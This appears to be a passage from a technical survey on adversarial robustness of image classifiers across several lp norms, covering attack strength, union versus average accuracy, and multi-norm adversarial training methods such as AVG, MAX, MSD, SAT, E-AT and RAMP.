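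Croce and Hein found in 2021 that both l1 versions of PGD handled the pixel range badly. After each step, these older attacks projected the perturbation into the l1 ball and then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which wasted budget. Suppose three values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the l1 budget is 0.6, and a step proposes to raise them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Projecting into the ball reduces each increase by 0.2, leaving 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves increases of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which use half the budget. The correct projection applies both limits together and gives 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, which use all of it. Applying the limits separately made large parts of the allowed set hard for the older attacks to reach.

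The pixel range also changes which step is best, because it forces an l1 attacker to spread the budget. For random images and a budget of 12, Croce and Hein calculate that the steepest step changes about 25 values on average. The best number of values to change depends on the image and the gradient, so a fixed share like SLIDE's suits some networks better than others. Among five settings, SLIDE's default of 1% worked best on most of Croce and Hein's twelve networks, but 3% was better on three and 0.1% on one.

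Croce and Hein's l1 version of APGD starts by changing a fifth of all values, about 614, and changes fewer as the best perturbation so far becomes sparser. It also starts with a larger ball than the permitted one, using a radius of 36 for the first 30% of the steps, 24 for the next 30%, and the true radius of 12 for the last 40%. Good perturbations tend to lie on the edges and corners of the l1 ball, which are easier to approach from a larger ball. On the two networks for which they plot the progress, 25 steps of l1-APGD were more effective than 100 steps of either older attack, even without the larger starting balls.

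They then built an l1 AutoAttack from l1-APGD, FAB and a new l1 version of Square Attack, and retested published networks on 1,000 test images. All values are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Network | l1 accuracy in the original paper | SLIDE, ten restarts | l1 AutoAttack | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
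| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 52.0 |

The first three networks were trained for multiple norms, and most or all of their drop comes from better attacks, since SLIDE, given ten attempts per image, came close to the original figures. But SLIDE alone would have revealed the drop in Xu and Yang's network, which they trained for l-infinity, so the original test must have been much weaker than the tools of the time allowed.

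A weak attack is most misleading when it is used for both training and testing. Croce and Hein trained a network in l1 with ten-step SLIDE. Around the 4,000th training step, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to zero while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high, so testing with SLIDE alone would have made the network appear robust.

### What a weak attack does to the average and the union

An error in one norm's robust accuracy shifts a three-norm average by a third as much. The 7.2-point correction in the table lowers the average by 2.4 points, and the 3.1-point correction lowers it by 1.0. The 1.4-point difference between these shifts is larger than the range of averages among the five multi-norm methods in Croce and Hein's 2022 comparison (53.4% to 54.2%). An older ranking by average may therefore depend on how much the l1 attack overestimated each network's robustness.

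How much a weak attack in one norm affects union accuracy depends on whether that is the norm in which the network is least robust. The table below uses two networks from Croce and Hein (2022). For the SAT network, the weak attack is hypothetical and overstates l1 accuracy by 7.2 points. For the l-infinity-trained network, from Engstrom and colleagues, the weak figure is the actual result of the Pointwise Attack on the same published model.

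| Network | l1 attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | strong | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| SAT | weak | 40.7 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 56.6 | 40.4 to 40.7 |
| l-infinity only | strong | 50.9 | 59.4 | 5.0 | 38.4 | 5.0 |
| l-infinity only | weak | 50.9 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 56.0 | up to 50.9 |

SAT's union accuracy barely changes, because nearly every image that fails in l1 still fails the l-infinity test. The other network has almost no l1 robustness, which only the l1 test can reveal. If the Pointwise Attack were the sole l1 test, this network's average would be higher than those of all five multi-norm methods, and its union accuracy could look better too.

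### Averaging over attacks and averaging over norms

Two different operations are called averaging. One takes the mean over several attacks in the same norm, which is a mistake. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) criticises DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, for scoring each defence by its average result instead of by the most effective attack against it. The paper also objects that DeepSec used attacks made for undefended networks without adapting them to the defence under test.

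Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 19.4%, 17.6% and 52.7% under three l1 attacks, a mean of 29.9%. Its accuracy falls to 16.4% if an attacker uses whichever attack works on each image, so the mean overstates its robustness to these attacks by 13.5 percentage points. Adding a useless attack makes the mean even more misleading. The network's clean accuracy is 92.0%, so a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise the mean to 45.4% without making the network any less vulnerable.

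Averaging over norms is one way to summarize the three robust accuracies, each of which is measured under a separate threat model. Within each threat model, the attacker can still choose any of the attacks. The average measures what it is defined to measure as long as all three accuracies come from strong tests.

### Counting survivors image by image

The 16.4% is lower than the result of even the best single attack, 17.6%, because the other attacks succeeded on a few images that the best one missed. Such a figure requires a record for each image, and union accuracy simply extends the record to all the norms:

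1. Fix one set of test images and use it in every norm.
2. Mark each image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation as a failure in all three norms.
3. Run every attack in every norm on the remaining images. Record a failure when the perturbed image stays within the radius and the pixel range and gets a wrong label.
4. In each norm, count the images with no failure. This gives the three robust accuracies.
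5. Count the images with no failure in any norm. This gives the union accuracy.

A tester can save time by dropping an image after the first successful attack on it. Within one norm, this does not change the measured accuracy. Across norms, the union accuracy is still correct, but the separate accuracies and their average become unreliable, because an image dropped after an l-infinity attack is never tested in l1.

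Without the record, the three totals only set limits on union accuracy: a floor as well as the ceiling already described. Let C be clean accuracy and a₁, a₂ and a∞ the robust accuracies. The union accuracy is smallest when the failures in different norms fall on different images as far as possible, which gives

$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 + a_\infty - 2C) \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; \min(a_1, a_2, a_\infty)$$

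The MAX network in the 2022 comparison has a clean accuracy of 80.4% and robust accuracies of 45.7%, 66.0% and 48.6% in the three norms. The robust accuracies add up to 160.3%, less than twice the clean accuracy, so the union accuracy could be as low as 0%. It could be at most 45.7%, the lowest of the three.

Multiplying the accuracies doesn't give the union accuracy either. If failures in the three norms were independent among the images that MAX classifies correctly without an attack, its union accuracy would be 22.7%, but the published figure is 44.0%. Failures overlap heavily, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images may be easier to classify robustly whatever the type of perturbation. Because the overlap varies, the union accuracy also can't be inferred from the lowest accuracy in any one norm. For the network trained only in l2, the lowest robust accuracy is 25.3% and the union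 accuracy is 20.9%.

### Sampling error

Many of these tests use 1,000 of the 10,000 test images to save computing time. For an accuracy p measured on N randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 45% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, or roughly ±3 points and ±1 point. Averaging the three norms narrows the range less than averaging three independent measurements would, because all three accuracies come from the same images and the failures overlap.

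The gap between two networks can be estimated more precisely if both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ affect the gap. Suppose network A gets 46% and network B 44% on the same 1,000 images. A withstands the attack on 60 images where B fails, and B withstands it on 40 where A fails. The standard error of the 2-point gap is then √(100 − 20²/1000)/1000, or 1.0 point. With two separate samples of 1,000 it would be 2.2 points. Readers can't make the paired calculation if a paper publishes only totals, because they don't know on how many images the networks' results differ.

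By this standard, the retested AVG and MSD networks of Maini and colleagues are effectively tied in l1, at 46.8% and 46.5%, a difference of three images. Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can raise or lower a figure, but even testing all 10,000 does not remove the error from a weak attack, which can only raise the figure.

### Defences that answer at random

The per-image record is reliable only if a network gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Randomised defences break this condition by adding fresh noise to the image or inside the network. Many diffusion-based defences also add noise to the image, then use a generative model to remove it, with the aim of removing the perturbation too. Each gradient then reflects only one draw of the noise, which can mislead an attack designed for fixed networks. Croce and Hein included randomised defences in their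 first large AutoAttack evaluation, but counting the surviving images for these defences also requires a rule about repeated tries.

Suppose that for every image the attacker has a perturbation that causes an error one time in ten, independently on each try. A test that checks each image once reports 90% robust accuracy, but if the attacker can submit each image ten times, robust accuracy falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With one check in each of three norms, robust accuracy would be 90% in each norm and on average, but union accuracy would be 0.9³, or about 73%, only because each image had three chances to fail. For a defence that errs at random like this, robust accuracy means little without the number of tries, and union accuracy isn't comparable with that of a fixed network.

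### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Newer test ensembles use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, instead of testing at a fixed radius. The robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε, so one run gives the accuracy at every radius. These figures are still upper bounds, because the attack may miss a smaller perturbation.

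Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine such attacks into ensembles for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity. For each image they keep the smallest perturbation that any attack found. They also limit computation, counted as passes through the network. Starting from zero, they repeatedly give more passes to whichever attack improves the ensemble most per extra pass. Some attacks get 100 or 200 passes instead of the maximum of 1,000, because further searching rarely helped.

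They tested the ensembles on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that they had not used in building them. In l2, an ensemble with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13 defences. In l-infinity, the ensembles matched or beat it on 10. In l1, the smallest ensemble did so on only 8, and it took 12,000 passes to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13. The extra computation made a clear difference in l1, the norm with the shortest history of careful testing. Scionis and colleagues add that public benchmarks still leave out sparse perturbations, which l0 and l1 attacks produce.

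The score measures how close an ensemble comes to the best result of the whole pool of attacks, whereas AutoAttack's output includes no estimate of how much it missed. But the score doesn't account for perturbations that every attack in the pool fails to find, so even with a perfect score, the gap between measured and true robust accuracy is unknown.

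## How models are trained for several norms and why the norms compete

All the multi-norm networks in the tables above come from adversarial training. With three norms, the trainer must choose which attacked images the network learns from. AVG, MAX, MSD, SAT, E-AT and RAMP differ mainly in this choice, and each trains the network to do well on a particular summary figure.

### AVG and MAX: all three attacks, or the worst one

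Tramèr and Boneh derived AVG and MAX directly from their two measures of robustness. Both methods start a training step by attacking every image separately in each norm. AVG then lowers the sum of the three losses, and MAX lowers only the largest:

$$L_{\text{AVG}} = \sum_{p}\max_{\delta \in B_p(\epsilon_p)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad L_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{p}\max_{\delta \in B_p(\epsilon_p)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

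Suppose the losses on one image are 2.0 in l-infinity, 0.3 in l2 and 0.7 in l1. A weight change that lowers the l2 loss by 0.2 and raises the l-infinity loss by 0.1 reduces AVG's loss from 3.0 to 2.9 but increases MAX's from 2.0 to 2.1. Under AVG, an improvement in an easy norm can therefore offset a worse result in a hard one.

If the loss were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, AVG's sum would be three times the average error, and MAX's loss would be the union error. In this sense, AVG targets average accuracy and MAX targets union accuracy. The match is only approximate because training uses cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

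MAX computes three attacks and discards the two with the smaller losses. Croce and Hein explain AVG as a way to avoid this waste, particularly when the losses are so close that the choice of the largest is almost arbitrary. But AVG needs memory for every attacked copy. Even with only two types of attack, Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size on their larger networks.

### MSD: choosing the norm at every step of the attack

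Maini and colleagues call the separate attacks in AVG and MAX "myopic", because each one searches a single ball and ignores the room that the other balls provide. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs one attack that can change norm along the way. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. From that point, try the l-infinity, l2 and l1 steps.
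3. Project each of the three results into the ball of its own norm.
4. Compute the three losses and keep the perturbation with the highest.

The network then trains on the final perturbation, which lies in at least one of the balls because MSD projects every candidate onto one. Like MAX, MSD targets union accuracy.

An attack can lose most of its perturbation when it changes norm, though. If every value has changed by 8/255, for instance, projecting into the l1 ball reduces each change to about 1/255. Late switches from l-infinity to l1 may therefore be rare. On the MNIST digits, Maini and colleagues reported 58.4% union accuracy for MSD and at most 42.1% for the earlier methods. Croce and Hein found almost no difference between MSD and MAX on CIFAR-10, so the advantage of a single attack seems to depend on the dataset and the set-up.

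### SAT and E-AT: one norm per batch

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch and attacks only in that norm. If the norms are equally likely, SAT's expected loss is one third of the sum of losses that AVG minimizes. Both methods therefore target average accuracy, but SAT's updates are noisier.

Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) also attacks each batch in one norm, but never in l2, because of the convex-hull argument described earlier. It chooses between l1 and l-infinity with probability

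$$P(p) = \frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

where err is the network's recent error rate under attack in that norm. E-AT takes these rates from the batches it has already attacked, so they need no extra computation, and it resets them at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training images).

Croce and Hein applied E-AT to a network with 48.1% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 7.7% against l1 attacks. If the error rates on the training images matched those on the test images, 64% of the first batches would receive an l1 attack. After three epochs, the accuracies were 44.3% and 48.7%, which would lower that share to 48%. The weighting matters most in such short runs. When training from scratch, alternating the two norms or choosing between them with equal probability already worked well.

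E-AT targets a weighted error that lies between the mean error over l1 and l-infinity and the error in the weaker norm. With the starting figures above, the weighted error is 77.8%, compared with a mean of 72.1% and an error of 92.3% in the weaker norm. E-AT also chooses one norm for a whole batch, while MAX chooses separately for each image, which is closer to how union accuracy works.

### RAMP: making two predictions agree

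RAMP, by Jiang and Singh, attacks every image in both l-infinity and l1 and trains on whichever perturbation gives the higher loss. To this it adds a term called logit pairing:

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \text{KL}\big(p_q(i)\,\|\,p_r(i)\big)$$

The network is already robust in the norm q and still has to become robust in the norm r. The sum covers only the $n_c$ images in the batch that the network classifies correctly under attack in q. For each image, $p_q$ and $p_r$ are the network's output probabilities under attacks in q and r. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. λ sets the weight of the term.

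Logit pairing targets union accuracy more directly than a larger weight on l1 would, because the extra term concentrates on images that the network already classifies correctly under attack in one norm. Jiang and Singh report that after an l-infinity-robust network was trained for one more epoch, RAMP kept 14% more union robustness on the training images than E-AT, and 28% more than training on l1 alone.

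The other part of RAMP, gradient projection, is meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy. Two copies of the network start from the same weights and train for one epoch, one on clean images and the other on attacked images. RAMP compares their weight changes layer by layer and adds the useful part of the change from clean training to the change from adversarial training.

### What each method costs

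Croce and Hein timed five of the methods while retraining a ResNet-18 that was already robust in l-infinity. The ratios in the table are calculated from their times.

| Method | Attacks on each image | Seconds per epoch | Relative to l-infinity training | Figure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | one | 151 | 1.0 | l-infinity accuracy |
| AVG | three | 479 | 3.2 | average |
| MAX | three | 466 | 3.1 | union |
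| MSD | one, with three trial steps per iteration | 306 | 2.0 | union |
| SAT | one | 161 | 1.1 | average |
| E-AT | one | 160 | 1.1 | between the l1 and l-infinity average and the weaker of the two |

MSD takes less time than MAX because its three trial steps share one gradient. An ordinary attack iteration runs the network forward once and backward once, while MSD runs it forward three times and backward once. If forward and backward passes took equally long, an MSD iteration would take twice as long as an ordinary one, which is close to the measured ratio. RAMP came later and isn't in the comparison. It attacks in two norms, so it should take at least twice as long as training in one, and its gradient projection also requires clean training.

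### Gains in one norm, losses in another

A method could in principle score as well in each norm as a network trained for that norm alone. Croce and Hein's experiments on switching norms suggest why this is difficult. They took networks robust in one norm, trained them for three more epochs on something else, and measured robust accuracy in all three norms. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The l-infinity and l2 networks are very large, and the l1 network is a ResNet-18.

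| First trained on | Then trained on | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l2 | −18.2 | +13.1 | +25.9 |
| l-infinity | l1 | −31.7 | +7.8 | +62.1 |
| l-infinity | E-AT | −11.3 | +11.3 | +50.2 |
| l2 | l-infinity | +15.4 | −8.2 | −23.2 |
| l2 | l1 | −13.9 | −6.0 | +34.3 |
| l2 | E-AT | +8.8 | −2.5 | +24.2 |
| l1 | l-infinity | +22.2 | +1.8 | −34.9 |
| l1 | l2 | +9.0 | +5.0 | −20.6 |
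| l1 | E-AT | +18.3 | +3.3 | −4.6 |

Extra training on l1 alone always lowered l-infinity accuracy, and extra training on l-infinity alone always lowered l1 accuracy. Some of this is probably forgetting, since nothing keeps a network's weights suited to attacks it is no longer trained on. The E-AT rows are a better test of competition between the norms because E-AT continues to train on both. Accuracy falls much less in those rows, but the network first trained for l-infinity still loses 11.3 points of l-infinity accuracy.

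### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether such losses are a failure of training or whether some tasks make them unavoidable. They call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other, and proved that l-infinity and l1 perturbations are mutually exclusive in a simple artificial task.

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

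$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The feature x₀ is strong, since it equals the label with probability p₀, which is at least one half and could be 95%. Each of the other features is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is shifted only slightly towards the label. If d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

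A classifier can use either x₀ or the weak features, but each is vulnerable to attacks in a different norm. An l-infinity attacker with a radius of 2η = 0.06 can't change the sign of x₀, but can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves their expected sum from 300 to −300. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can barely change that sum, but can turn x₀ from 1 into −1.

For these two radii, the theorem states that every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two norms. Always answering +1 does equally well. The proof needs only the two attacks just described:

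| True label | Attack | x₀ looks like label | Weak features look like label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l-infinity | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l-infinity | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | l1 | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows describe inputs with exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The bottom two rows form another such pair. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs like those in the top pair, and b the same probability for the bottom pair. Then

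$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a), \qquad \text{acc}_\infty + \text{acc}_1 = 1$$

Stronger attacks could only lower these accuracies, so their average can't exceed 50%. Union accuracy is never higher than the average, so it can't exceed 50% either.

### What the theorem leaves open about real images

The proof depends on a clean split between one strong feature and many weak ones, and on radii large enough to reverse each group completely. It does not show that photographs have this structure. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Even within the same family of artificial tasks, they found other settings where a non-linear classifier can be robust to both norms.

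On CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 robustness probably don't exclude each other completely. If the radii leave every true label unchanged, as researchers intend, a classifier robust to both attacks exists, even if nobody has trained one. No such classifier exists for the artificial task, where the l-infinity and l1 accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. On CIFAR-10, the large l-infinity network in the table above reached 54.3% and 58.3% after E-AT, a total of 112.6%.

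The theorem also has little bearing on l2. Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to pairs of dual norms, for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, as long as p is below 2. The l2 norm is its own dual, so the argument does not pair it with a competing norm.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments show that the norms partly compete. They trained wide ResNets for 80,000 steps at their smaller l-infinity and l1 radii and tested them on 1,000 images. The last row of the table shows what one network could achieve if it matched the best single-norm network in each norm and its failures in the different norms fell on the same images as often as possible.

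| Training | l-infinity | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 16.4 |
| l1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 59.8 | 53.1 |
| AVG | 64.1 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| MAX | 65.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| No competition | 71.0 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |

(The averages here follow from the two accuracy columns. Tramèr and Boneh print 44.9 and 60.0 for the single-norm networks.)

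MAX scores 4.5 points lower than the last row in average accuracy and 5.1 points lower in union accuracy. It beats AVG by 1.6 points in average accuracy, which AVG targets, although a gap that small on 1,000 images is weak evidence. A method that targets a metric evidently doesn't always score higher on it than one that doesn't.

Both multi-norm networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they could fit both kinds of attacked image and fell short only on new photographs. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features that are robust in both norms. More or better training data might therefore reduce the competition on CIFAR-10, whereas no amount of new data would help in the artificial task.

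### Competition among 21 attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, looked for competition among a much larger set of attacks. They used attacks in the three norms, 17 "semantic" attacks such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, and one attack based on a model of human perception. They started from an l-infinity-robust ResNet-18, trained it on one attack after another for three epochs each, and measured how each stage changed robust accuracy under the other attacks.

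The entries in the resulting matrix add up to −0.355, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. If the entries are fractions of 1, the total is 35.5 percentage points spread over all the pairs of attacks, so it is a poor guide to any particular pair. It is also less informative than the asymmetry between the two kinds of attack. Training in the lp norms improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness in the lp norms. Each stage seems to have continued from the previous one, in which case the entries also depend on the order of the attacks.

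Wang and colleagues explain the losses by how far the weights move during each stage. Let R be the average loss over two attacks, Δθ the change in the weights while training on one of them, and ψ the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for that attack. For a small change,

$$\Delta R \;\lesssim\; -\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

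where λmax is the largest curvature of R. The first term is the benefit of moving in a roughly useful direction, and the second is the cost of moving too far. The average loss is sure to fall only if

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The limit shrinks as the angle between the two attacks' weight updates widens, and the formula gives no safe distance once that angle reaches 90 degrees. The bound is local and conservative, so robustness won't necessarily fall if training exceeds it. Still, it may explain why SAT and E-AT, which change norm from batch to batch, can work better than training in long stages on a single norm.

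CAS treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each training step uses one attack. CAS is more likely to choose an attack if the loss under that attack has been falling quickly, if the losses under other attacks tended to fall while it was in use, or if it has rarely been tried.

After ten epochs with all 21 attacks, the methods had similar results on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over five runs. The overall average gives half the weight to the three norms and half to the other 18 attacks. The times are averages over CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. PCGrad removes conflicting parts of the gradients before combining them.

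| Method | Average over three norms | Overall average | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 52.9 | 51.5 | 2,391 |
| SAT | 53.8 | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| Fixed order | 54.0 | 51.2 | 2,375 |
| AVG | 53.5 | 51.5 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 53.8 | 52.1 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 52.9 | 51.8 | 2,408 |

AVG and PCGrad take about twenty times as long as the others because they run every attack at every step. CAS has a slightly higher overall average than the other fast methods but ranks near the bottom on the three norms. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Switching attacks in a fixed order gave the highest average over the norms. Wang and colleagues found that adding more semantic attacks to CAS training slightly but steadily lowered lp robustness. Their main comparison reports only averages, so it can't show whether any method protects the same images against every attack.

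### The optimiser matters too

Published comparisons of training methods usually don't examine the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacks fixed and compares three optimisers, which are stochastic gradient descent (SGD); AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately; and Muon, which works on whole weight matrices.

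Muon replaces the matrix of accumulated gradients with an approximation of the nearest orthogonal matrix. This keeps the directions of the update but gives them all about the same strength, so no single direction can grow abruptly in one step. This may be linked to robustness because the product of the layers' largest stretching factors limits how much a small change in the image can alter the output. Muon limits the size of each update, but it doesn't force these factors to be small in the finished network.

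For multi-norm training, Yan and colleagues drew either l-infinity or l1 for each batch and trained for 100 epochs at the usual radii. They report results for the final network and for a "best" one, selected by its l-infinity robustness on a small validation set. The table gives union accuracy for the best network first and the final one second.

| Architecture | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
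| PreActResNet-18 | 40.4 / 35.1 | 36.5 / 32.4 | 39.3 / 37.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 37.2 / 35.0 | 37.9 / 37.1 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5 / 33.3 | 34.7 / 34.6 | 39.2 / 11.1 |
| ViT-B | 29.6 / 24.8 | 12.0 / 13.5 | 27.0 / 19.2 |
| ViT-L | 32.5 / 26.6 | 11.2 / 10.6 | 28.2 / 21.6 |

Muon gives the best union accuracy on the two wide ResNets, although its lead on the smaller one is only 0.15 points. SGD is ahead on the other three architectures, including both vision transformers (ViT), where AdamW nearly fails. In a small ImageNet trial, SGD reached 20.2%, Muon 16.2% and AdamW 2.5%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reached 40.6% on WideResNet-34-10, more than Muon, SGD or AdamW.

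The 11.1% for Muon is due to l1 accuracy, which fell from 47.7% in the best network to 11.1% in the final one. Accuracy in l-infinity fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, and l2 accuracy rose slightly. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines late in training, and recommend stopping early. The network may also have adapted to the ten-step l1 attack used in training, as Croce and Hein's SLIDE-trained network did. In either case, training on both norms until the end did not keep the network robust in both.

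Training the largest ResNet with SGD took 51 hours and 59 minutes on both norms, compared with 51 hours and 47 minutes on l-infinity alone. The same run would take almost a week with AVG, based on the ratio of training times that Croce and Hein measured, so researchers with large networks prefer to attack in one norm per batch.

On PreActResNet-18, changing from AdamW to SGD raised the best network's union accuracy by 3.8 points. Croce and Hein compared five multi-norm methods on the same architecture, and the results differ by at most 3.9 points. A difference of that size between two papers could therefore come from the optimiser and its settings as easily as from the choice between AVG and MAX.

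## What the average over norms measures and what it leaves out

Under attack in three norms, a test image can survive in all three, in two, in one or in none. Let q₃, q₂, q₁ and q₀ be the shares of images with each result. The sum of the three robust accuracies counts an image once for every norm in which it survives:

$$a_\infty + a_2 + a_1 = 3q_3 + 2q_2 + q_1$$

Dividing by three gives the average, and the union is simply the first share:

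$$\text{average} = q_3 + \tfrac{2}{3}q_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}q_1, \qquad \text{union} = q_3$$

The average therefore gives partial credit. An image that survives in two norms earns two thirds of a point, even though an attacker who chooses the norm can still break it. Of the five invented images used earlier, the ship earns a full point and the frog and the cat earn two thirds each. That makes 2⅓ points out of 5, or 46.7%, while the union counts only the ship, which makes 20%.

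### A network that lives on partial credit

A clear example is a ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained only against l-infinity attacks and used as a starting point for other experiments. Its robust accuracy is 48.1% in l-infinity, 59.8% in l2 and 7.7% in l1. The average is 38.5%, but the union, the share of images that withstand all three attacks, is 7.7%. The other 30.8 points, four fifths of the average, come from images that withstand one or two of the attacks but not all three.

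Partial credit can hide an improvement as well as a weakness. After three more epochs of training with E-AT, the same network's union accuracy was 42.2%, more than five times what it had been, but its average had risen only from 38.5% to 53.7%. The network had gained 41.0 points in l1 and 8.3 in l2 and lost 3.8 in l-infinity, and the average divides the net gain by three. Most of the l1 gain came from images that went from partial to full credit. Each of these adds one image to the union's count but only a third or two thirds of an image to the average's.

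### What an average implies about the union

The union can't exceed the lowest of the three accuracies, and it is at least their sum minus 2C, where C is clean accuracy. The shares show where this floor comes from. Only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack can survive in any norm, so q₁ + q₂ is at most C − q₃, and

$$a_\infty + a_2 + a_1 \;\le\; 3q_3 + 2(q_1+q_2) \;\le\; q_3 + 2C$$

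If a paper omits clean accuracy, the reader has to assume it could be 100%, so the floor becomes the sum minus 2, or zero if that is negative.

A reader who has only the average A knows less, because the lowest accuracy is missing too:

$$\max(0,\; 3A - 2C) \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; A$$

The lowest possible union accuracy for a given average is zero until the average passes two thirds of clean accuracy. For a network with 84% clean accuracy, that threshold is 56%, which is higher than the average of any ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's comparisons at the usual radii. If such a network has an average of 53%, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 53%.

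The floor on union accuracy rises above zero in easier tests. With the l-infinity radius cut to 2/255, the E-AT network that Jiang and Singh trained has a clean accuracy of 87.2%, and its accuracies under the three norms add up to 192.8%. Subtracting twice the clean accuracy from that sum gives a floor of 18.4%. The cruder floor, which subtracts 200%, is still zero because the result is negative. The published union accuracy is 55.4%, 37 points above the better floor.

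These limits guarantee that union accuracy is low when the average is low, but they guarantee very little about it when the average is high.

### A published ranking that reverses

In their main comparison of networks trained from scratch, Jiang and Singh report accuracy in each norm and in the union, but no average. The averages below are calculated from their figures. Jiang and Singh copied the results for the other methods from Croce and Hein and added two versions of RAMP, with different weights λ on the logit-pairing term. All values are percentages, except partial credit, which is in percentage points.

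| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, equal odds | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 13.7 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 44.0 | 9.5 |
| MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 9.4 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 9.5 |
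| RAMP, λ = 5 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 8.8 |

(Jiang and Singh label the first row simply "E-AT", but its figures match a variant that Croce and Hein list separately, which picks l1 or l-infinity with equal probability. Standard E-AT has the same union accuracy and an average of 54.2%.)

The three methods with the highest averages have the three lowest union accuracies. RAMP with λ = 5 has the highest union accuracy and, by a few hundredths of a point, the lowest average.

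From the first row to the last, l-infinity accuracy rises by 3.3 points, but l2 accuracy falls by 1.7 and l1 accuracy by 5.3, so the average falls by 1.2 points. The union depends mostly on l-infinity accuracy, which is the lowest of the three in every row and never more than 1.7 points above the union.

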